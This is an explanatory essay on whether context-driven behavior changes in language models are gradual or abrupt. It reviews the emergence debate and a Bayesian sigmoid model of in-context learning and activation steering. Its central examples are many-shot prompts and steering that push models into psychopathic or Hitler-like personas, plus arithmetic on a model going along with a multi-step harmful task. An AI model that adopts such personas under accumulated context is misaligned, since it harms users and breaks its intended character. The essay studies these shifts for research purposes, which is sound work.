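# Are in-context behavioral shifts in language models gradual or abrupt?

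## What counts as a gradual or an abrupt change

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its answers depend on the text it has just read and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. As the text grows longer, the answers can change even though the weights stay the same. Some researchers describe these changes as drift and others as sudden switches.

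Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, a series of statements and asked whether each was something it would say, yes or no. One set of questions tested for psychopathic traits, such as a readiness to do whatever it takes to get one's way. Without any examples, the model leaned against the psychopathic answers. They then put up to 128 other questions before the new one, each with the answer a psychopath would give. A few such examples barely changed the model's answers. With more, the answers changed fast and then levelled off close to full agreement with the psychopathic character. The paper calls this learning curve sudden but also fits it with a smooth formula, which is consistent because "sudden" has more than one meaning.

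### Terms and quantities

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; English averages about four tokens for every three words. The context is all the text available to a model when it produces its next output: instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. A shot is one worked example in the context; the psychopathy experiment used from 0 to 128 shots. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by its context, without any change to its weights. N is the amount of evidence in the context, measured in shots unless tokens or turns are specified.

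Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let p be the probability of the behavior being studied. If p is 0.8, about 80 of 100 sampled answers will show the behavior. Experimenters who can see the token probabilities don't have to count answers. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

The log-odds of a behavior are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the behavior's probability. They are 0 when p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −4.6 at 1%. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), and its graph is a stretched S. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to only 2.7%. So if a behavior starts out rare and its log-odds rise at a steady rate, its probability will barely change at first, then rise quickly,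 then level off near 100%. A power law, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of another, can describe diminishing returns. If total evidence grows as N^0.5, where N is the number of shots, then 100 shots carry only ten times the evidence of one shot. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted combines a sigmoid with a power law.

### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Often "abrupt" just means steep, which is a matter of degree and depends on the length of context considered. For example, a behavior might start at log-odds of −5, or a probability of 0.7%, and gain 0.5 in log-odds with every shot. It reaches its crossover point, the amount of context at which the new behavior becomes as likely as the old one, at 10 shots. Its transition width, the amount of context over which its probability goes from 5% to 95%, is about 12 shots. If the gain were 0.05 per shot, the crossover would move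 to 100 shots and the width would grow to about 118. The curve would have the same shape, stretched tenfold. In a conversation of 20 shots, the slower shift would not be noticeable, while on a plot of 10,000 shots both shifts would look like sudden jumps.

In a true jump, p moves much further between two neighboring amounts of context than the trend on either side would predict. In a kink, p doesn't jump, but its slope changes suddenly. Context comes in whole tokens, so nobody can test for a discontinuity in the strict mathematical sense, which requires points arbitrarily close together. Experimenters can instead use smaller steps, going from shots down to single tokens, and see whether the change spreads out. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after five to ten harmless biographical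 facts, with the 50% point near six. A sigmoid fits their data, but a transition with so few steps is hard to tell from a jump.

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park et al., 2025) introduced graph tracing, a task that may produce a kink in performance. The model reads a random walk over a hidden grid or ring of unrelated words and has to continue it with a valid neighbor. The model can copy an earlier step only once the walk has returned to a word it has already visited, so performance could start to rise at a definite point.

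Averaging can also hide abrupt changes within individual conversations. Suppose that in each of 100 conversations, the model switches at a single turn from never showing a behavior to always showing it. Five conversations switch at turn 11, five more at turn 12, and so on up to turn 30. The average rises in a straight line, five percentage points a turn, from 0% at turn 10 to 100% at turn 30, even though each conversation is always at either 0% or 100%. If most of the switches fell near the middle of the range, the average would form an S-curve instead, which would be just as misleading about the individual conversations.

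### What averages do to a switch

Averaging across learners can make abrupt changes look gradual, a problem psychologists have met in studies of human learning. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each performed near chance until one block of trials and almost perfectly from then on. The switch came at a different block for each learner, around block 50 of 100 on average, so the group curve rose gradually and showed what "no participant was doing". When they aligned the learners' records on the block where each successful run began, the average showed the jump. People in two earlier experiments on learning category rules showed the same pattern. Their accuracy rose from about 0.55 to about 0.96, with nearly all of the increase between two successive blocks of six trials.

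Lining up the runs creates some of the jump, because the blocks just before the switch can't contain high scores. A high score there would have counted as part of the successful run. Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner, 10,000 times each, and found this distortion negligible for a change as large as the human one. For small changes, it could account for the whole effect. If p wanders between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, lining up every run on its first value above 0.5 produces a step from noise. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* adds a related caution from research on practice that smooth curves often explain data that look like steps, and only a very large number of observations can distinguish the two.

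Gradual and abrupt changes should be easier to tell apart in language models, since an experimenter can read p itself at every point instead of a string of right and wrong answers. But most published curves are averages. Bigelow and colleagues say their formula fits averages of model behavior best, rather than the raw data. Its predictions correlate with those averages at 0.98 on data held back from the fit. That correlation doesn't show what happens along a single sequence of examples. In the graph-tracing experiments of *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), each curve is a mean over 200 trials with a band for the standard error. The band measures the uncertainty in the mean. If half of the trials sat at 0 and half at 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the band would extend only 0.035 either way, even though no trial was near 0.5.

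Smoothing along the context has a similar effect. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tracks a model's internal representations of words and averages them over a sliding window of 50 tokens. This reduces noise, but it would also make an abrupt change at a single token look like a gradual change over about 50 tokens.

### Thresholds, axes and gaps

Averaging hides jumps, whereas a threshold can make a small change look like one. Suppose more context moves p, the probability that the model shows the behavior, from 0.49 to 0.51, a change in log-odds of 0.08. If the model samples its answers, the behavior goes from appearing in about 49 of every 100 answers to about 51, which is hard to notice. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it goes from never showing the behavior to always showing it.

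A forced choice registers only which side of the middle an answer falls on, so it can rank shifts very differently from a rating. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had another model try to persuade GPT-5 over ten rounds of conversation. They measured GPT-5's position both as a forced choice between two opposing statements and as a rating from 0 to 100. When the persuader relied on information, the forced choice shifted by 72.7%, the most of any technique, while the rating moved by 29.4 points. Appeals to values shifted the forced choice least among the five techniques, by 60.8%, but moved the rating most, by 35.6 points. The model answered a different question for each measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a threshold.

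The scale of the horizontal axis can also mislead. Suppose p rises in a straight line from 0% at 0 shots to 100% at 128 shots. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of N takes up the same width, p is about 1% at 1 shot, 6% at 8, 25% at 32, 50% at 64 and 100% at 128. Half of the rise falls in the last doubling, so a steady change looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. A logarithmic axis can also hide an uneven change. If p gains ten points with every doubling, from 10% at 1 shot to 80% at 128, the plot looks steady even though half of the rise is over by about 11 shots. Logarithmic axes are common in this literature; *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses one in base 2. They fit a wide range of N on one page, but an ordinary axis better reflects what a person experiences in a conversation, which grows one turn at a time.

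Widely spaced measurements can also hide whether a change was gradual or abrupt. Geng and colleagues also tested how belief shifts with the length of what a model has read, measuring it at 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. A behavior that went from 5% to 95% between 30,000 and 32,000 tokens would appear in such data as low, low and high, and so would one that took the whole interval from 20,000 to 80,000. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) follows changes in a model's representations at five context lengths between 64 and 1,024 tokens, which is enough to establish the direction of change but not its shape between those points. Taking too few samples at each point can make a gradual change look abrupt. A behavior with p at 1% will be absent from all 20 sampled answers 82% of the time, so its slow early rise looks like a flat zero and whatever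 follows looks sudden.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

The best-known argument over whether such jumps are real is about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one arithmetic benchmark, the performance of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply above chance at 13 billion parameters.

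Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the researcher's choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with some probability, and the answer earns credit only when all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is the per-token probability raised to the power L. For a five-token answer, per-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 give scores of 3%, 33% and 77%. The second increase in per-token probability is smaller than the first, but it raises the score more. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, whose leaps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply.

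Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on outputs from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sharp curves for multiplication and addition became smooth. When they kept the strict metric but added test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotation had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent emergent ability in small image-reconstruction networks, whose error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with error below a cutoff. They attributed apparent emergence to the choice of metric, too little test data, and too few large models on the plot, but said that none of this rules out real emergent abilities.

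The replies fall into two groups. The more interesting replies accept the premise and test whether abrupt changes also appear in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates training checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks and finds that the probability of the correct choice starts to rise at the same tipping point as accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities that coincide across several continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the models split into a group that succeeded on longer sums and a group that failed. The mean across seeds changed smoothly with size while the most common result jumped,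 much as in the example of the 100 conversations. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that the all-or-nothing metric measures what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of no use to them. Wei also points to a task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, where the continuous loss still has a large kink.

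Researchers also disagree about how to score sharpness. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues borrowed divides a curve's total range by the median size of its steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies it to four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median of the three steps (5, 10 and 70) is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%. When a curve has only four points, no formula is much better than visual inspection.

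Together, the replies refute the broader suggestion that a better metric will remove every jump, though it does remove some, and the mathematical point still holds.

### Size, training and context

This evidence is about model size and training time, not context. Each point in a plot against model size is a separate model with its own weights. The points in a plot against training time come from one network whose weights keep changing. As the context grows, the weights stay fixed and only the input changes.

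A model can acquire the ability to use context abruptly during training and still change its behavior gradually as it reads a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a rough gauge of in-context learning. This advantage appeared abruptly, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed constant. But an average over two positions in thousands of texts provides very little information about how a finished model's behavior changes within a single text. The reverse is also possible: a network could take months of training to acquire a mechanism that switches its behavior abruptly. The phrase "phase transition" makes it easy to confuse change during training with change within a context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,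 2026), a large survey of research on the internals of models, covers phase transitions in its chapter on how networks learn during training.

The arithmetic does carry over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a hidden score that changes smoothly, combined with a cutoff, yields an apparent jump. The derivation is the same with N in place of model size. The effect of raising p to the power L also carries over. If a harmful task takes ten steps and the model must go along with each of them, a rise in p from 0.7 to 0.9 per step raises the chance of completing the whole task from 3% to 35%, assuming the steps are independent. Wei's rejoinder applies here too, since a user who gets the completed task doesn't care that the per-step probability rose gradually.

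The BIG-Bench statistics don't show what share of reported jumps along the context comes from metrics, and several context experiments, including those of Bigelow and colleagues, already use probabilities and so avoid the usual cutoff. Using p still affects the shape of the curve. Because p is a curved function of the log-odds, a behavior with a rapid middle phase in p may follow a straight line in log-odds. Switching between these scales can make a curve steeper or flatter, but it can't create or remove a true jump, because both scales are continuous and rise together. Only a cutoff can create a jump, and only averaging, smoothing or missing data can hide one. Claiming a jump is therefore a stronger claim than claiming a steep curve, and an experiment can test it.

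The number of examples in context is also easier to vary in small steps than model size. When critics objected that emergence might be an artifact of testing too few model sizes, Wei could fairly answer that nobody has models at every size. But anyone with a model and a list of examples can test 57 shots, then 58.

### What a study has to report

To judge whether a change is gradual or abrupt, a reader needs p at each N for each run (a single sequence of examples or a single conversation), or at least a histogram of those values near the crossover point. A mean of 50% is a gradual change if every run is near 50%, but a collection of abrupt switches if half the runs are near 0% and half near 100%. Zhao and colleagues did the equivalent across seeds and settled a question that they could not have settled from the mean.

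Studies should measure the probability of the behavior, and also report log-odds where that probability is close to 0 or 1. If a company provides only text, not probabilities, the study should report the smallest probability it could have detected, which depends on the number of answers sampled at each point. If the behavior takes many steps, the study should report figures for each step as well as for the whole behavior.

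The values of N should be close together where the change happens. A coarse pass at 1, 2, 4, 8 shots and so on will find that region with few measurements. A second pass through the region, at every shot or even every token and plotted on a linear axis, can then distinguish a steep curve from a jump. The second pass doesn't require a new model for any of its points.

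## How accumulating evidence produces an S-shaped curve

A behavior that starts out rare will follow an S-curve if its log-odds rise steadily as the context grows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model is in effect guessing what kind of text it is reading. Each new example then multiplies the odds of one guess over another by some factor, which adds to the log-odds. On this account, the curve can be steep without a sudden switch inside the model.

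### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt when it had been trained only to predict the next token. For example, after the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

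Xie and colleagues start their explanation from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call the document's latent, or hidden, concept. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it in the same way. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes this as "locating" a concept that the model already acquired in training.

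In the mathematical version, the model's prediction is an average of the next-word predictions that each concept implies, weighted by the probability of each concept given the prompt. Seeing n examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. This ratio is negative if the wrong concept predicts the examples less well than the right one. If r is −0.5, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight to 0.7% of what it was. The right concept therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and the model predicts as if it had selected that concept.

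Prompts don't look like training documents. A prompt can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which no biography does, and such jumps add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still reaches the best possible predictions as the number of examples goes to infinity, provided that the information within each example outweighs the error from the jumps between them. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet. The theorem covers only the limit, so it doesn't describe how the predictions change as examples accumulate.

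Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. They then gave the networks prompts of 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Networks trained on only one concept learned nothing from the examples, and networks trained on all five failed on prompts from new concepts.

Two other results from these networks don't fit a smooth accumulation of evidence, even though the networks were built to match the theory. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas independent pieces of evidence should add up to the same total in any order. In some settings, the first few examples lowered accuracy before further ones raised it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format of the prompt was distracting at first.

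If the model is locating a known task, then the topic, the format and the set of possible answers are all evidence of which task it is, along with the pairing of questions with answers. The Stanford AI Lab post describes experiments by Min and colleagues on 12 models and 26 datasets, in which replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text reduced it by up to 16 percentage points more. The pairing matters more for unfamiliar tasks. The same post mentions that GPT-3 learned an invented mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports, which it could only have learned from the pairs. The post suggests that a model might handle such a case by combining several familiar concepts.

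### From prior odds to a probability

With only two hypotheses, the path is easy to derive. Let c be the target concept, for example that the person answering is a psychopath, and let c′ be the alternative that they are not. Let x be the context. Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after reading the context. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second compares how well each hypothesis predicts the context. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

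posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence

The sigmoid function then converts the posterior log-odds into a probability.

Suppose the probability of c starts at 1%, which is a log-odds of −4.6, and each example is three times as likely under c as under c′. Each example then adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. The probability of c is 8% after two examples, 45% after four, 88% after six and 98.5% after eight.

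Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a behavior equals the model's belief about c. If the model is 45% confident that it should answer as a psychopath, it gives the psychopathic answer 45% of the time. "Belief" here is shorthand for a number that fits the outputs. Equating the two assumes that the behavior always occurs under one hypothesis and never under the other. This is a reasonable approximation for a yes-or-no questionnaire but a poor one for a hard task, where a model may correctly infer what the user wants and still fail half the time.

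Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) dealt with such a case in *Belief or Circuitry?* by adding a floor and a ceiling to the same kind of curve, which they fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on graph tracing. Accuracy starts at a baseline p₀ and rises to a maximum q, and the sigmoid determines how far it has risen between them. When the belief is at its halfway point, accuracy is halfway between p₀ and q, which need not be 50%.

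### Why later examples count for less

Later examples seem to add less evidence than earlier ones. If every example added the same amount, log-odds would rise in a straight line with N. Power laws fit the learning curves well, and Bigelow and colleagues built the diminishing effect into their formula in two steps.

They first scored each hypothesis using a rule that Goodman and colleagues proposed in 2008 for how people learn concepts. A hypothesis loses one unit of log-likelihood for each answer it predicts incorrectly. Every answer in the psychopathy prompt is one a psychopath would give, so c has no errors and c′ has N. The evidence for c is therefore N units, before any discount.

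The discount is based on the observation that a model's surprise at each new example, measured as its negative log-likelihood, falls roughly as A/n^α, where n is the example's position, A is a constant and α is the discount exponent. Summed over N examples, this surprise is about γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Dividing by N, the total evidence without a discount, gives the discount factor γN^(−α), which reduces the evidence from N to γN^(1−α).

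With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first example adds one unit of evidence and the 100th adds only 0.05.

The second step is weaker because Bayes' rule doesn't imply it. Bigelow and colleagues took the derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which models how small networks trained on mixtures of tasks shift their preference during training between memorizing the tasks they have seen and generalizing to new ones. In that paper, the power law describes how error falls as the amount of training data grows. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the same form applies to examples in a context, and only the fit to data can justify that assumption.

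The discount may be a sensible response to overlapping examples, though. A reasoner who treated every example as independent would have an α of 0, but 100 questions about psychopathic traits overlap a great deal, and a reasoner who noticed this would give the later ones less weight. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret α this way for graph tracing, where successive steps of a walk are correlated. The same exponent could also come from a model's limited ability to use a long context, and fitting α doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

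The derivation also covers mixed evidence, although every answer in the persona prompts fitted the persona. If k of the N examples contradict c, the net evidence is γN^(−α)·(N − 2k). If a quarter of the examples contradict c, the net evidence halves, and with α = 0.5 the crossover takes four times as many examples. If half contradict c, the net evidence stays at zero and there is no crossover.

### Adding steering to the formula

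Activation steering is a second way to change behavior without changing the weights. An experimenter adds a direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find a direction, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the activations for answers that match the persona, did the same for answers that don't, and subtracted the second average from the first. They multiplied the result by a steering strength m. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

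Their formula assumes that steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis that activations are sums of concept directions, which are nearly at right angles. If so, a simple classifier can read off a concept's log-odds by measuring how far the activations extend along that concept's direction. Moving the activations m steps along the direction then raises the log-odds by a·m, where a depends on the direction's length. This amount doesn't depend on the text, so steering has the same effect as changing the prior. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a simplified model, in which steering multiplies the probability of each next token by an exponential factor. Multiplying odds by an exponential factor adds to the log-odds.

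Putting the parts together gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where

- m is the steering strength, with 0 meaning no steering;
- a is the change in log-odds per unit of steering;
- b is the prior log-odds, which is negative for a behavior that the model leans against;
- N is the number of examples in the context;
- γ is the strength of the evidence;
- α is the discount exponent, from 0 (no discount) up to but not including 1.

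Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This makes sense only if a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favors the behavior, or is evenly split, before it reads any examples.

### Three worked cases

The cases below leave out steering (m = 0) and set γ to 1. Probabilities of 5% and 95% correspond to log-odds of −2.94 and 2.94, which I round to −3 and 3.

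| Prior b | Discount α | p = 5% at | Crossover N* | p = 95% at | Transition width | Width ÷ quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| −6 | 0.5 | 9 | 36 | 81 | 72 | 8.0 |
| −20 | 0.5 | 289 | 400 | 529 | 240 | 0.8 |

The quiet period is the stretch before the behavior reaches 5%. These figures are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements of any model.

In the first case, the behavior starts at a probability of 0.25%, and six examples bring it to 50%. In the second case, the prior is the same but later examples count for less. The total evidence after N examples is the square root of N, so it takes 36 examples to collect the six units needed for 50% and 81 to collect the nine needed for 95%. The curve is also lopsided, since it takes 27 examples to climb from 5% to 50% and another 45 to reach 95%.

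In the third case, the behavior starts with a probability of about two in a billion. After 128 examples, where many experiments stop, its probability is still below 0.02%. It reaches 5% at 289 examples and 95% at 529. The transition takes more than three times as many examples as in the second case, but the quiet period before it is 32 times as long. Under discounting, a stronger prior against a behavior delays the change and spreads it over more examples, but makes the transition shorter relative to the quiet period.

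Without a discount, a stronger prior only delays the change. With b = −20 and α = 0, the transition runs from 17 to 23 examples, the same width of 6 as with b = −6. The discount makes a late transition wider because each unit of evidence takes more examples to collect by the time the change begins.

For these cases, the transition width equals N* × 6/((1−α)·|b|), which is also a good approximation for other values of α when the prior is strong. The strength of the evidence, γ, affects the width only through N*, so how abrupt the change looks relative to the wait before it depends only on the prior and the discount. With α = 0.5, if each example were twice as informative, the transition would come after a quarter as many examples and be a quarter as wide.

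Steering shifts the same curve by changing the prior. If a = 1, a steering strength of 1 raises a prior of −6 to −5 and lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 25. With a prior of −20, it lowers the crossover from 400 examples to 361. The second reduction is larger in number of examples (39 rather than 11) but smaller as a proportion (about a tenth rather than almost a third).

### Testing the formula on personas

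Bigelow and colleagues first released their experiments in 2025, revised the paper in March 2026 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used five questionnaires of 1,000 statements each, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements in each questionnaire and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona just by learning to say yes.

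The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and further tests used Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each questionnaire, Bigelow and colleagues tried 25 context lengths from 0 to 128 shots and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. At every combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each followed by a random new question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. For each model and questionnaire, they fitted the formula to the 725 averages from 29 of the steering strengths, estimating only four parameters: a, b, γ and α.

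As predicted, the probability of the persona's answer followed a sigmoid when plotted against N^(1−α), which removes the effect of the discount. Positive steering reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, and negative steering increased it. With the number of examples fixed, the probability also followed a sigmoid in the steering strength, as expected if the log-odds change linearly with it.

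Because the two effects add in log-odds, the same change in steering can shift the probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the number of examples. In the second worked case, with a = 1, changing m from −3 to 3 raises the probability from 0.01% to 5% with no examples, from 3% to 92% with 30, and from 88% to nearly 100% with 121. Bigelow and colleagues measured the same pattern. When they mapped behavior against context length and steering strength, a narrow boundary separated the region where the persona dominated from the region where it didn't. Near the boundary, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering changed the behavior sharply. With long contexts, the models agreed almost fully with the persona at every steering strength in the range where the formula held.

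The correlation of 0.98 with held-back data is an average over the five questionnaires for Llama-3.1-8B. It comes from repeatedly leaving out a few neighboring steering strengths, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing data. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. For Qwen, the two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91, and for Gemma both were 0.97.

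The correlation for crossover points is the more informative of the two. Many of the 725 averages sit on a plateau near 100%, which almost any S-shaped formula would get right, whereas predicting N* requires locating the steep part correctly. But both tests hold out steering strengths rather than context lengths, so they show that the formula can fill in the curve for a new steering strength when it has data from nearby strengths at all context lengths. They don't show that a fit to the first 20 shots would predict behavior at 100, which is what forecasting a shift would require.

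The choice of behaviors also favors the formula. Bigelow and colleagues deliberately picked personas that models lean against at first but adopt almost completely within 128 examples. That was a sensible way to study the whole curve, but it excluded behaviors that never shift or that level off halfway, so the results provide little evidence about how many behaviors have such a curve.

### Larger models, flipped labels and stronger priors

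One of three further tests used Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times as large, and the change came faster. In the formula, a weaker prior against the personas, stronger evidence per example or a smaller discount could explain this.

Another test replaced personas with a classification task. The model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the labels in the context's examples were scrambled, so to do well it had to adopt their new meanings instead of the usual ones. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's behavior at 0.96, so the S-curve isn't limited to role-play or yes-or-no questions.

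The fit was worse for traits that models already tend to agree with, such as an interest in science or music, where the correlation fell to 0.87. One likely reason is that a behavior that starts near or above 50% has less room to increase, so noise makes up more of the variation. These traits are also a harder test because they lack the long rise from near 0% to near 100% that makes an S-curve easy to fit.

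The prior is hard to measure when a behavior starts out very rare. Priors of −15 and −20 both correspond to probabilities near zero, so the fit has to infer b from later behavior, and a lower prior combined with stronger evidence can produce a similar curve. Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran into this problem with graph tracing. They proposed that models start with lower priors for more complex graphs, and their fits gave a grid a lower prior than a simpler ring. In one condition, though, the fitted baseline prior reached −15, the lowest value they allowed, and would have gone lower without that limit. They warn that this may have biased the estimated difference between the two graphs.

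Their experiments do support another consequence of the formula. They mixed stretches of a walk on the grid with stretches of one on the ring, and assumed that only the grid stretches count as evidence for the grid. If half of the context comes from the grid, the model should need twice as much context to reach the crossover. The crossover for the grid came later as the share of context from the ring grew.

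### Where the formula stops working

The formula has only two hypotheses, c and not-c. That suits a questionnaire about one trait, but a real conversation can push a model toward many characters at once. If c competes with several specific alternatives, evidence against one of them may raise the probability of another instead of c, so the probability of c may not follow a single sigmoid. Bigelow and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their use of one method for constructing steering directions. Most of their evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their fits describe averages rather than single sequences.

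Steering adds to the log-odds only within a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, this relationship held for strengths between about −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questionnaires, and between about −1.5 and 1.5 on the two about nihilism. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, even with a long context full of examples, whereas the formula predicts ever greater certainty. *Why Steering Works* (2026) argues that stronger steering increases a model's tendency toward the target concept but also pushes the activations outside the range in which the model produces coherent text. This could explain the move toward 50%, which would then reflect a model that no longer works properly rather than uncertainty between the answers.

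Steering also worked well in only one or a few layers of each model, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. It had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which could mean that some models don't represent these traits as simple directions, or only that the method failed to find the right directions.

Even within the valid range, the a·m term describes steering that stays on while the model reads the evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested what happens when steering stops before more evidence arrives. They showed models a series of coin tosses, steered them once at the end of the series toward expecting more heads or more tails, and then added sixteen new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12% of the steering effect survived, compared with 42% of the effect of real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place,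 so the new evidence removed most of it, which a constant term in the log-odds can't explain. But in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with a different architecture, 40% of the effect survived when they steered at sixteen positions, compared with 29% for real tosses.

Li and colleagues also found that the number of observations is a poor measure of how much evidence a model takes from them. They worked out how many new tosses matched the influence of 64 earlier ones. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the answer was between 20 and 53 when the earlier tosses were written out one by one, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized as a count. For a Bayesian observer, it would be 64 in both formats. So a value of γ or α fitted to one format may not apply to another, even when the information is identical.

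The same evidence also moves some models more than others. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how far 16 pieces of evidence move a model's log-odds toward the truth about a scientific hypothesis, regardless of where the model started. Qwen3, without step-by-step reasoning, moved by about 1.0 and Claude Opus 5 by about 0.3. Starting from 50%, these shifts would bring them to 73% and 58%. Going from 5% to 95% takes a shift of 5.9, so with 16 pieces of evidence like these, neither model would come close to completing an S-curve, and a plot of its probability would look like a gentle slope.

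## Learning curves over hundreds of examples

A model's context window, the most text it can read at once, limits how much of a learning curve an experiment can trace. At 100 tokens per example, a 2,000-token window holds about 20 examples and a million-token window holds 10,000. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues note in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) that many translation studies stopped below 20 examples.

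Longer windows removed that limit, and caching made the longer experiments affordable. A model can process a fixed set of examples once, store the results and reuse them for every test question. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, calculate that the computation for each question then grows in proportion to the length of the examples instead of its square. Even so, Lu and colleagues spent more than $30,000 on their experiments.

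Agarwal, Singh and colleagues began the systematic study of these long curves in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), using prompts with hundreds of examples. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 study found strong gains on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training data, and that its results sometimes matched those of specialized systems. But the curves differed between tasks, and the largest number of examples didn't always give the best result.

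### Steady gains, plateaus and declines

Translation still shows the steadiest gains. Lu and colleagues had four models translate from English into ten languages, such as Efik and Ladin, with 0 to 1,000 examples. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. With randomly chosen examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 34.4 at 5 examples, 37.5 at 50, 40.2 at 250 and 41.7 at 1,000, a gain of about one point each time the number of examples doubled. The scores don't follow an S-curve, probably because they average over thousands of word choices that each shift at a different point.

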